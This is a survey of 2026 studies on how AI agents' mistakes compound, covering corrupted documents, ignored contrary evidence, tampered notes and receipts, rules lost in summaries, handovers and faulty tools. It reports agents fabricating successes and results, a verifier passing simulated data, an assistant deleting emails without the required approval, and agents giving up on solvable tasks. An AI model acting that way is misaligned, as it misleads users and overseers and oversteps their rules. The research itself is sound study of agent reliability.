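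The results for Qwen3 may not conflict. In the running sum, the earlier mistakes belong to other steps, and a model that works out the current step afresh can ignore them. Cheng and colleagues gave the model a wrong solution to the problem it was solving and told it to read it. Thinking may protect a model from mistakes in other steps but not from a wrong solution to the current one. An agent that retries a failed step with its old attempt still in the record is closer to the situation Cheng and colleagues tested.

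### Damage that builds up in a document

Starting each step with an empty history would prevent self-conditioning, but mistakes can also spread through the files an agent edits. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of 310 work environments in 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each edit takes place in a new session, where the model sees the current document, an instruction and some related files it doesn't need, but none of its earlier answers.

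The measurement relies on edits that a second edit can undo. In one environment, the model splits a charity's accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one in date order. A perfect model would recover the original. The researchers chain ten of these round trips (20 edits) and compare the result with the original after each one. They wrote a separate scoring program for every domain. The recipe program, for example, gives 40% of the score to the ingredients, 40% to the steps and 20% to the tips, and treats 200 g and 0.2 kg as the same amount.

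The table shows the average score for six of the 19 models, where 100 means the document is intact. The last column shows how many runs lost at least ten points in a single round trip.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a sudden loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
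| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The best three models lost 25% of the content on average, and all 19 together lost about half. Some differences between models appeared only after many edits. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20. Results also varied by domain. Seventeen of the 19 models could edit Python code with almost no loss, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached a score of 98 in only 11 of the 52 domains.

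The averages fall smoothly, but individual documents degrade in sudden drops. Most round trips did little or no harm, while losses of ten points or more in a single round trip accounted for about 80% of all the damage. Stronger models had fewer of these large losses, and had them later. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly altered it, and a person skimming the document is less likely to notice alterations than deletions.

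GPT-5.4's losses slowed as the damage accumulated. It kept 94.3% of the content in the first round trip. If it had lost the same proportion each time, it would have had 56% left after ten, but it had 71.5%. The slowdown might only mean that some documents are fragile and break early while others survive. It could also reflect repetition, since most environments had fewer than ten editing tasks and the researchers reused them. In a longer test of 100 edits, the losses slowed further but never stopped, and GPT-5.4 ended with less than 60% of the content.

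Four GPT models did worse at editing documents when Laban and colleagues gave them a simple harness with tools for reading files, writing files and running code. After 20 edits, the models scored an average of six points lower than they did without tools, and GPT-5.4 scored three points lower. They made about 8 to 12 tool calls per edit and processed two to five times as much input. Code can let an agent change part of a document without rewriting all of it, but these tasks require an understanding of the text, so a short program can rarely do them. GPT-4.1 used code for only 10% of its edits and GPT-5.4 for 45%. For the rest, they mostly wrote out the files themselves.

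Microsoft, which employs the researchers, points out in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* that that harness was basic. It adds that production systems can reduce the damage with checking loops and specialised tools, and that the score doesn't measure whether a user would be satisfied. The 25% figure therefore describes models from early 2026 working without checks. The note gives no results for newer models, but they may well do better, since scores rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

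### Evidence that agents had and did not use

In DELEGATE-52, the model never sees the original again, so it often cannot discover the damage. Agents in other settings frequently have evidence of their mistakes. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles exchange messages. Most of the tasks were research questions.

They traced each failure back to the earliest error that led to it. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the failure typically became visible after a further 67% of the run. In 42% of the runs, the error was a bad decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact or the result of a check it had never performed.

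In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on that evidence. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on anyway. One agent, whose job was to verify results, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

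An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan that changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief, so they soon got stuck in the same way.

The run with the renamed chat account, which comes from a different collection, follows this pattern. The agent first went wrong by renaming its own account instead of searching the user directory for Alex Turner. After it messaged the wrong colleague, its record contained the false belief that it had asked Alex, and the agent never acted on two results that showed otherwise. The agent had also changed something outside its record, so correcting its belief would not have restored the account's name. The 95 runs can't show how common such damage is, because in 92 of them no agent changed anything in a shared or outside system.

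A language model, Anthropic's Claude, did all the annotation for this study. A separate instance read each run in full and completed a 38-field form. Wang and colleagues made two checks that didn't depend on it:

- For 88 runs, they compared Claude's starting point for the error with a step that human annotators had earlier labelled as decisive. The two were at most one step apart in 59% of runs. Claude's choice came earlier than the human one in 37 runs and later in 11.
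- They searched the text of 184 original runs for crashes. In 25 of them, a content filter had stopped the run and the harness had then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

The first check is some evidence that errors enter early. Neither check tests the figures of 72% and 88%, which depend entirely on Claude's reading of the runs. The sample also contains only failed runs. Agents that notice contrary evidence and act on it probably succeed more often, so agents in general probably ignore such evidence less than 88% of the time.

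*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs by coding agents working in a command-line terminal. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, but two people reviewed each run and decided every label. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). The agent responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed ones. Part of that gap may come from the method, since the researchers counted responses in failed runs only up to the point after which they saw no recovery, which gave agents in those runs less time to respond.

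Agents often wasted many steps after the point where recovery ended. Only 18% of failed runs stopped soon afterwards. In 24%, the agent detected a problem but kept repairing the wrong thing, and these runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. In 26% of failed runs, the agent fabricated a success, usually starting at or after the point where recovery ended.

### Whether the first mistake decides the outcome

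Agents make many mistakes that don't matter in the end. For *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators marked every mistake in 50 failed runs and counted 381, or 7.6 per run. Only one mistake in each run was critical, meaning it was the earliest one that the agent could have corrected and then succeeded, if its later work was also correct. The agents later repaired 62% of the other mistakes. Another 31% lasted until the end, and 7% remained without affecting anything, as when an agent miscounted four search results as two and never used the number. Zhao and colleagues found at least one mistake in 71% of their successful runs.

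Rahman and colleagues report worse results, with only 30.5% of runs succeeding after a first mistake. But they count a step as a mistake only if it leads the task away from any path that could still solve it, which excludes many of the small slips that Qi and colleagues count. Recovery also depended on feedback from the environment. Software agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered because the environment exposed them, while computer-use agents noticed more of their mistakes but stayed stuck.

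The critical mistake is hard to find among so many harmless ones. TrajDebug, a method proposed by Qi and colleagues, looks for steps that conflict with text it can quote, such as an instruction or an earlier tool result. It groups steps that share the same wrong idea, checks whether the agent later corrected it, and discards mistakes that did not affect the outcome. A language model then picks the critical step from those that remain. Across seven test sets, the step it picked matched the human label in 34% of runs on average, compared with 31% for the best model given a plain prompt. On coding runs averaging 120 steps, the match rate was only 24%.

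Labels like these record someone's judgement about a finished run. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested such judgements by experiment. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent, rebuilt the exact state of the files at many points in each run, and restarted the agent from those points, about 331 times per run. The share of restarts that succeed from a given point estimates the agent's chance of success there. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program. In that run, 9 of 32 restarts from just before the step succeeded, compared with none of 32 from just after it.

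Four language models had also marked the first mistake in each run. Shen and colleagues tested 95 of the marked steps and found no drop in the chance of success at 64 of them. Redoing one of those 64 steps alone would rarely have helped this agent. The steps could still have been harmful. The method compares each action with what the same agent would usually do next, so a mistake that the agent nearly always makes causes no drop.

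Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, compared runs from 488 cases in which a model had both succeeded and failed at the same task. For each task, Lee listed the tools that most of the successful runs used, then measured how closely each run kept to that list.

The five studies place the trouble at different points:

| Study | What it located | How | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Earliest error that led to the failure | A language model read each run | Median 18% of the run |
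| Zhao and colleagues | Error that determined the failure | Human annotators revised a model's draft | Median step 7 (median run length 27) |
| Shen and colleagues | Largest drop in the chance of success | Restarts | Median 28% of the run |
| Qi and colleagues | Earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run | Three human annotators | Often the middle or later (486 runs) |
| Lee | Difference in tools between successes and failures | Comparison of tool calls | No clear difference in the first half |

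Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. Qi and colleagues used customer-service conversations and large coding projects, where agents spend a long time gathering information before making a decision that could ruin the run.

Lee's conclusion that agents drift gradually, with no single early decision determining failure, is harder to fit with the other results. Lee bases this partly on the finding that an unusual tool call made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. But the measure uses only tool names, so it can miss an error when an agent opens the right file but misreads it. Shen and colleagues found that the largest drop usually came at a step where the agent was only reading, and in 35 of their 47 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit. Lee's measure would miss many such reading errors, which may cause the unusual tool calls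 later in the run.

A failed run may also have no single decisive step. In 17 of the 47 runs that Shen and colleagues restarted, one drop accounted for at least half of the total loss in the chance of success. In the other 30, the chance fell gradually over several steps. A second, weaker agent showed a similar split, with 20 sudden failures and 40 gradual ones. When the researchers tested their procedure in simulation, it found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. It was much better at finding the point after which the agent had almost no chance left, which typically came six steps later.

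## Corrupted plans, memories and action records

An agent can fail because its notes are wrong, even if it follows them faithfully. If the office agent's notes list 14 people instead of 24, it can do every later step correctly and still leave ten people without lunch. Whether it discovers the error depends on what other evidence it has and whether anything prompts it to check.

### Editing an agent's notes

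*Don't Lose the Thread* tested this on agents with two tools for managing their own memory. One tool saves notes containing the agent's plan and the facts it has confirmed. The other clears the conversation and restarts the agent with only its instructions, the question and those notes. The researchers edited the notes by hand in runs on GAIA research questions.

When the plan was altered just after the agent wrote it, the agent followed the altered plan to the end without objecting. The altered plan was plausible, and the agent had not yet gathered any evidence to check it against. The agent probably still had its original plan in the conversation, which only a reset clears, but it apparently didn't compare the two plans.

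When the researchers altered a confirmed fact several steps after the agent had recorded it, the agent often noticed. The search results supporting the fact were still in the conversation and contradicted the new version. But when the researchers altered a fact that the agent had recorded before a reset, the agent never recovered, because the reset had deleted the search results supporting it.

The researchers call this last kind of corruption undetectable in principle, which seems too strong for an agent that can search the web. The agent could look the fact up again, although a note that records only the fact gives it no reason to. The researchers suggest storing a pointer to the source with each fact, so that the agent can check the fact after a reset.

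This was a small manual probe that reported patterns without counting them, so it can't show how often agents catch a corrupted note.

Notes also become outdated without tampering, and agents may rely on them even when better evidence is available. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave models an outdated stored value and a tool that always held the correct one. Larger models resisted a plain outdated note, but a note made to look recent hurt their performance most. Adding metadata to the notes helped every model but was enough only for the larger ones. *STALE* (2026) tests a subtler case with 400 scenarios in which a later observation makes a memory outdated without directly contradicting it. For example, an agent might have a note that a colleague works in Paris and then read a message about her new commute in Berlin.

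### Correcting the record but not the world

Models tend to make more mistakes when their record shows earlier ones. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing earlier mistakes from the record without correcting the mistakes themselves.

Their first experiment used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills the empty slots of a grid, such as the meals in a weekly plan. The agent queries tools to find what belongs in each slot and then sets a value. The researchers took 319 runs in which an agent had set a wrong value and saved each run's exact state about two thirds of the way through. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from each saved state with four versions of the record. The wrong value remained in the grid in all four.

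Recovery is the share of the next three empty or wrong slots that hold the correct value when the continuation ends.

| Version of the record | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Original, showing the agent setting the wrong value | 50.1% |
| Original plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Original plus a truthful note that identifies the error and gives the correct value | 65.8% |
| Falsified, showing the agent setting the correct value | 43.7% |

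The truthful note raised recovery by 15 points over an empty note of the same length in the same position. The falsified action lowered recovery by 6 points compared with the original record. Both edits showed the model the same correct value, so recovery must depend on more than seeing that value. If models only copied values from their record, the falsified action should have raised recovery above the original record's level.

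A model may use the record to decide what work remains, and so not revisit a slot that appears finished. That would explain only the 2.3 points lost on the slot with the false entry. The other 4.1 of the 6.4 points were lost on other slots, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for this larger part.

Of the 15.2 points gained from the truthful note, 11.6 came from the slot it named. In separate runs, a note that pointed out the wrong value without giving the right one made no detectable difference, while a note with only the right value gave most of the benefit. This limits the practical use of the result, because a harness that finds a mistake often won't have the correct value.

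The truthful note and the falsified action differ in more than whether they are true. The note appears as a user message, leaves the wrong value visible and implies that work remains, while the falsified entry appears as the agent's own completed action. Models may pay more attention to an error when a user seems to point it out. Separating these effects would require testing a false note and a truthful edit of the action. Most continuations also reached their 24-step limit, but the gap between the two edits had already appeared after six steps, when nearly all of them were still running.

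### Receipts that disagree with the database

The second experiment used AppWorld, which simulates everyday applications, such as email, on top of a database. The agent carries out requests by writing code. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped an agent after its first successful change to the database in each of 65 groups of tasks. They then varied the receipt (the result returned for the action) and the database independently, so the database could differ while the receipt stayed the same. The receipt showed either success or failure, and the database either contained the change or did not. The same two models continued from all four combinations, for 1,040 continuations in total.

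| Receipt | Change missing from database | Change present in database |
|---|---|---|
| Reports success | 28% (false receipt) | 49% (true receipt) |
| Reports failure | 45% (true receipt) | 38% (false receipt) |

The percentages are the share of runs that completed the whole task. When the change was missing, replacing the true failure receipt with a false success receipt lowered success from 45% to 28%. When the change was present, a success receipt raised it from 38% to 49%. The effect of the receipt therefore depended on whether the change was present, which statisticians call an interaction. The difference between the two effects was 27 points, with a 97.5% interval of 14 to 42.

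After a success receipt, agents sent the same request again in 53% of runs if the change was missing, compared with 10% if it was present, so in many runs they probably noticed that something was wrong. False failure receipts led to duplicate actions, which in the office task would mean ordering the lunches twice. In tasks where the original action had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added an identical second row in 51% of runs after a false failure receipt, compared with 4% after a true success receipt.

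The researchers later repeated the test with six more models, bringing the total to eight. The interaction was clearly positive in seven models at the 95% level and in six at the stricter 97.5% level. GPT-4o-mini met neither level. It repeated the request in more than half of its runs in every condition, perhaps because it made little use of the receipt.

The wording of the receipts may explain some of the interaction. The success receipt was a short confirmation such as "Draft created," while the failure receipt included an explicit statement that no data had changed. That statement gives an agent a stronger reason to repeat an action than a vaguer error message would, so the test may overstate the harm from vaguer messages.

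The interaction was also much smaller on AgentCE-Bench. When Pakhomov and colleagues repaired the wrong value in both the grid and the record, agents did only 1.6 points worse with the rewritten record than with the original, a difference indistinguishable from zero. But GPT-5.5 still did 5.5 points worse with the rewritten record, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. Rewriting the record may therefore sometimes hurt performance even when the environment is repaired too.

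Neither experiment estimates how often an agent's records differ from the actual state of its environment in practice. In the original AppWorld runs, all 72 database changes reported as successful had really happened, so the false receipts in that experiment were entirely artificial. On AgentCE-Bench, agents declared 1,074 of the original runs finished, but 393 of those still contained a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed as stored. An agent can easily mistake such a receipt for confirmation that the value is right.

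### Following flawed guidance

Agents also follow plans that other people or systems wrote, such as manuals, recorded demonstrations and advice saved from earlier tasks. Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Blind Following*, built a benchmark called MIRAGE to measure what happens when this guidance is flawed. The goal itself is always clear and every task remains solvable. The guidance can be flawed in four ways:

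- Incomplete guidance leaves out a step or a piece of information.
- Incorrect guidance contains a false detail, such as a weapon recipe that doesn't work.
- Underspecified guidance is too vague or compressed to follow directly.
- Misaligned guidance was correct until the environment changed, for example because roadworks blocked the route.

MIRAGE has three simulated environments where agents find their way around a village, collect ingredients and cook dishes, or craft a weapon and defeat a boss in a dungeon. It also has 450 tasks on realistic copies of websites. The table shows success rates for GPT-4.1-mini and for people in the two simulated environments where Fu and colleagues also ran tests without guidance.

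| Guidance | Navigation, agent | Navigation, people | Game, agent | Game, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 85% | 96% | 70% | 61% |
| Incomplete | Not tested | Not tested | 48% | 67% |
| Underspecified | Not tested | Not tested | 52% | 83% |
| Incorrect | 72% | 72% | 12% | 44% |
| Misaligned | 65% | 78% | 42% | 78% |
| None | 30% | 44% | 16% | 33% |

In the game, GPT-4.1-mini did about as badly with an incorrect recipe as with no guidance. In navigation, it still did much better with flawed directions than with none, but GPT-4o-mini did worse, succeeding on 19% of tasks with incorrect directions and 32% without any. Cooking was easier, and GPT-4.1-mini's success rate there never fell below 91%.

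People did better in the game with three kinds of flawed guidance than with correct guidance. Fu and colleagues suggest that flawed guidance can make people more attentive, which might explain the difference. But only five people took part, so the difference may be noise.

Some agents had the evidence they needed and still followed the guidance. In one cooking task, the agent followed the guidance to a farm for corn, but the corn wasn't ripe. The agent then found corn in the store but decided not to buy it because, according to the guidance, it should come from the farm.

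In the website tests, GPT-4o completed 87% of tasks on a copy of Reddit with complete guidance, 37% when the guidance skipped steps, 35% when it described the same steps loosely, and 11% with no guidance. Fu and colleagues also varied how many steps they removed and found that guidance missing half its steps was sometimes worse than none.

Warning the agent that its guidance might be wrong did not reliably help. In the cooking environment, a warning with an example of recovery raised success from 48% to 60% when ingredients had gone missing from storage, but lowered it from 65% to 58% when the guidance was correct. It didn't help agents whose directions gave the wrong distances. A general warning doesn't identify the faulty step, so the agent may start to doubt correct instructions too.

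These tests used older, mostly small models, and newer ones may recover more often. Because the tests supplied the flawed guidance at the start, they don't measure what happens when a plan changes halfway through a run.

### What a summary leaves out

When a harness compacts a long history, the agent writes a summary that guides the rest of the task. This summary replaces the evidence it was based on, much like the notes that survive a reset in *Don't Lose the Thread*. Summaries can contain false statements, but researchers have mostly studied what they omit, particularly the user's rules about how to do the work.

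*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment based on a February 2026 incident. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, deleted emails from the inbox of Meta's director of AI alignment, although she had told it to confirm before acting. In the experiment, an agent running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had to suggest emails to delete and wait for the user's approval before acting. In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction and a prompt to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

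The rule survived in 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the summary had lost the rule, and in two of the 25 (8%) where the summary had kept it. Repeating the rule after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so losing the rule was an important cause but not the only one.

In a wider test, summaries kept an average of 17% of the rules that researchers had inserted into long histories. When a small model collected the user's rules in a separate list and the harness attached that list to the summary, more than 90% were kept. The 17% figure comes mainly from open models, and some of the histories were separate conversations on similar topics joined together, which may have made the rules easier to lose. But even when rules occurred naturally in coding tasks, summaries kept at most 29% of them.

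Larger and newer models keep more constraints when they summarize their work, but they still lose some. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, asked agents to rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying, no internet access, and an original implementation. The summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but on average about one of the three rules was missing from the first summary and about two were missing by the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.7. Once a summary drops a rule, the next summary can't restore it because it has no other source for the rule.

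Benchmark scores hardly reflected these losses. Across three sets of long tasks, compacting earlier or later made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Salle and colleagues argue that agents can lose context and still do well on these benchmarks because the goal never changes and they can reread their work from files. A rule that the user gave in conversation may not be in any file, so the agent may be unable to recover it after compaction.

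The same pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions. Language models extracted 269 user instructions from the sessions and checked whether the next summary kept them. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The study doesn't show that these losses changed the agents' behaviour. In the program-building test, agents that broke the rules had started doing so before the first summary.

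### Handing a task to another agent

A handover creates a similar problem because the new agent has no record of the earlier work except the files and any account it receives. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent running the open model Qwen3.6-27B at 181 points, then handed the work to the same model and to two others, Gemma and Devstral. Each successor received the same files, either alone or with the full action history, a free-form summary or structured notes.

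Giving the successor any account of the earlier work cut the typical number of actions and results it needed by 20% to 59%. The effect on success was smaller. The full history raised the share of solved tasks by 6 to 15 percentage points, while summaries and structured notes clearly improved it for only one of the three models. But the full history made the successor's first prompt about nine times as long as it was with a summary or notes.

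Information about failed attempts seems especially useful. Agents that took over with only the files needed the most work when the previous agent had failed a test and made a first attempt to fix it, because the files didn't show what that agent had tested or why it had made its last change. A summary that left out the failure would omit the same information.

KC and Budathoki gave successors only truthful accounts and told them to check the files first, so their results show the value of an accurate handover under favourable conditions. The AppWorld experiment is closer to a bad handover, because nearly all of its models continued another model's work and some received a false receipt. But it changed only one receipt at a time. No study here tests a complete summary or handover note that presents unfinished work as done.

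Together, the experiments suggest that such a note should include what the agent did, what it got wrong and whether the mistake has been fixed. For example, "I ordered 12 lunches, but 24 people are coming, and I have not changed the order" is safer than "lunch ordered". The successor should still look up the order, since the note could be wrong.

In *Do Not Restart*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) build that check into the handover. Their method draws up a fixed list of the remaining obligations before the new agent proposes any actions, and marks an obligation complete only when there is live evidence for it. Across five environments, it was about as accurate as having a strong model do the whole task, at 22% to 35% of the cost. However, an obligation missing from the list can go unfulfilled even if every check passes.

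## Tools that fail or return wrong data

An agent's notes can match what its tools returned and still be wrong, because tools can return incomplete or false data. A loud fault produces an error message that any agent can read, but a silent fault produces a result that looks ordinary, so the agent has to work out for itself that something is missing or false.

### Kinds of fault and the right response

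Faults also differ in how long they last. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) uses three terms from dependable computing. A permanent fault recurs on every call until someone repairs the cause. A transient fault soon goes away by itself. An intermittent fault comes and goes, often in bursts.

The right response depends on both properties, as these invented examples from the office task show.

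| Duration | Loud fault | Silent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | The caterer's website times out once. Try again. | The website shows an old price once. Notice that it looks wrong and reload the page. |
| Intermittent | The website works on some calls and fails on others. Wait, retry a few times, then use another source. | The price changes from one call to the next. Check another source before relying on either price. |
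| Permanent | The agent has no permission to open the sign-up sheet. Look for another copy or tell the manager. | The sheet always returns 12 rows. Compare the number with another source, because the same call will return the same rows. |

An agent often can't tell from one timeout whether the fault will pass, so a retry or two is sensible. In some of their tests, Kaynar and colleagues put similar advice in the prompt of a second model that supervises the agent. They also advise looking up the correct name of a missing file and treating damaged data as unavailable if one retry doesn't fix it. If no other route exists, the agent should honestly report what failed. Retrying is safest for calls that only read data, since repeating an order could place it twice.

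### Why half the data can be worse than none

Kaynar and colleagues built their test environment, RetryRealistic, from real files, databases, a local web server and a restricted command line, so a denied permission is a real error from the operating system. The minimum number of tool calls ranges from two to seven across the 30 tasks, and every agent had a limit of 20 steps. The table shows how the 2,100 runs with a planned fault ended.

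| Agent | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 26% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33% | 19% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 68% | 6% | 27% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often.

In one run, an agent had to add up a company's revenue, but its tool returned only half the rows. The agent added these correctly and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", but the true total was $48,750. The reported total looks plausible, so a manager reading the report would have no reason to question it.

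Missing data led to more fabrication than any other fault, and this was true for every agent.

| Fault | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data missing | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Garbled output | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| Permission denied | 7% | 15% | 78% |
| Timeout | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Login required | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| Locked database | 55% | 6% | 39% |

The 38% may be an underestimate. In 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, it changed nothing.

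Agents rarely succeeded after being denied permission to use a file, partly because they weren't allowed to change file permissions in the test. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success rate after a denial rose from 10% to 82%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4%. Outside a test, someone may have locked the file on purpose, so an agent that unlocks it could exceed its authority.

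To test whether what a tool returns causes agents to fabricate, the researchers injected a fault at the same point in each run and varied only the tool's response. Agents fabricated in 35% of runs after a misleading partial result, 20% after a valid but empty one and 16% after an explicit refusal. For DeepSeek-V4, the rate was 25% after a partial result and zero after a refusal. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, it was 37% and 33%, so that model often made up an answer even when the tool gave it no data.

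Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees them, without retrying or flagging a problem, and builds its answer on them. A rival explanation is that agents retry repeatedly, run short of steps and then invent something. The researchers tested the rival explanation by counting how often agents retried the same visibly failing call when retrying couldn't fix the fault.

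| Retries | Runs | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| 2 | 84 | 19% | 12% | 69% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 11% | 7% | 82% |

These figures count against the rival explanation, but they don't show that retrying prevents fabrication. A shortened result produces no visible error, so runs with missing data fall into the first row almost automatically. After a denied permission or a login error, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. A separate count gives better evidence for silent ingestion. In 554 of the 609 runs where missing or garbled data reached a targeted call, the agent repeated that call at most once, and 28% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication.

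Written reasoning seems to help agents catch bad data. When the researchers had agents choose actions without writing out any reasoning, correct answers stayed at about 46%, but fabrication rose from 17% to 26%. With missing data, fabrication rose from 38% to 52%.

Telling agents never to invent a value lowered the fabrication rate from 17% to 14% overall, but when data was missing, the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that treats half the rows as the whole table doesn't detect that its total is unsupported.

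Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found an even larger difference between loud and silent faults. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values, such as an account balance, that it could get only from a tool, and every tool result was unusable. When the result's status was "error", the model never misled the user under the main prompt. When the status was "ok", it stated an unsupported value or gave a false reason for withholding one in up to 45% of responses.

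That 45% covers results in which a redaction mark replaced the value. It includes answers that repeated the mark as if it were the value, which a user would probably notice.

Shortened results misled the model in only 3.5% of responses. This seems to contradict RetryRealistic, but Sethi and colleagues cut the text off before the requested value, so the value was visibly missing. Missing data is most dangerous when what remains is enough to produce an answer, as in the revenue example, where the remaining rows still added up to a total.

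### Noticing a problem and telling the user

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured separately whether agents notice a fault, change their next action and still reach the goal. It tested six models on 24 tasks, with one reasoning and one ordinary model from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91% of trials with a loud fault and 59% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 27% of trials where the tool had worked correctly, so some of the 59% may be false alarms that coincided with a fault.

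Kraishan scored recovery by comparing the final state of the environment with the state the same model reached in a fault-free run. Two fault-free runs matched only 63% of the time. The match rate fell to 40% when a tool disappeared, but it was 60% when a tool returned a wrong value, which is within normal variation. A wrong value that an agent only reads can end up in its report without changing any database, so checking the final state is not enough when the report is part of the job.

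In Kraishan's study, the reasoning models noticed faults 9 percentage points less often than the ordinary ones but changed their next action 10 points more often. Their recovery rates were about the same. These results are hard to reconcile with RetryRealistic, where removing written reasoning increased fabrication. The scoring may be part of the explanation, because a model that spotted a fault in its private reasoning but didn't mention it would have been counted as missing it.

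In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) corrupted the results of a web search, a second model that summarises documents, and a program that runs code. On the arithmetic problems, two Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes reported the false number as their answer. In 88% to 96% of those runs, the models had mentioned a conflict in their reasoning, and in 64% to 73% their reasoning had included the correct number. Across all models in the search and code tests, only 4% of the answers that used false content included a warning to the user.

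The 14 models in the main test adopted plausible false content in 68% of cases for web search, 40% for summaries and 36% for code. Trusting a search over memory is often right, especially for facts that change. Yang and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that a model had answered correctly without a tool. False search results still replaced the right answer 56% of the time. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth without a tool, but several answered "Albert II" after reading the altered search results.

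Six models adopted 40% of the false results when they came from the code tool, but only 2% when the user supplied the same output in the prompt. The two conditions also differed in whether the model could use tools, so the gap can't be attributed to the source of the results alone.

Models show a similar weakness on mathematics problems. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), Claude Haiku's accuracy fell from 100% with working tools to 72% when the tools returned plausible but false results. Claude Sonnet's fell from 100% to 81%. Each figure is based on about 30 problems, so the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

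### Finding another route

An agent that notices a broken tool still has to find a way around it. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. The agent can't see the full list of tools, so it has to search for them by describing the information it has or needs. The shortest solutions take five to nine tool calls.

The researchers then blocked some of the useful tools and put substitutes in their place. Suppose the agent needs a tool that looks up the status of a refund. The benchmark has three kinds of substitute:

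- A tool with an explicit failure returns an error, such as "endpoint unavailable".
- A tool with an implicit failure returns a wrong value, such as a refund status of "tuna".
- A misleading tool does a related job, such as looking up the status of the order.

At least one working route always remained. GPT-5.4 solved 51.90% of the tasks when nothing was blocked, about 30% when only one route remained, and 11.36% when that route was the longest one. Part of the drop from 30% to 11.36% is probably due to the route's length alone.

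Implicit failures lowered accuracy most for all four models in this comparison. After such a failure, agents passed the wrong value to a later tool in 42% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 56%. They never passed an error message to a later tool. Misleading tools did little harm. They made up at most 3% of the substitutes that any model called, probably because their names and descriptions made them easy to recognize.

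The models also failed in different ways. In the blocked tasks, GPT-5.4 said in 81% of its failures that it couldn't provide the answer, although its prompt stated that every task was solvable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama-3.3-70B usually gave a wrong value (66% and 72% of their failures), and Gemini 3.5 Flash usually kept searching until the run ended (85%). Admitting failure does less harm than reporting a false value, but here it also meant that the agent gave up on tasks it could have finished.

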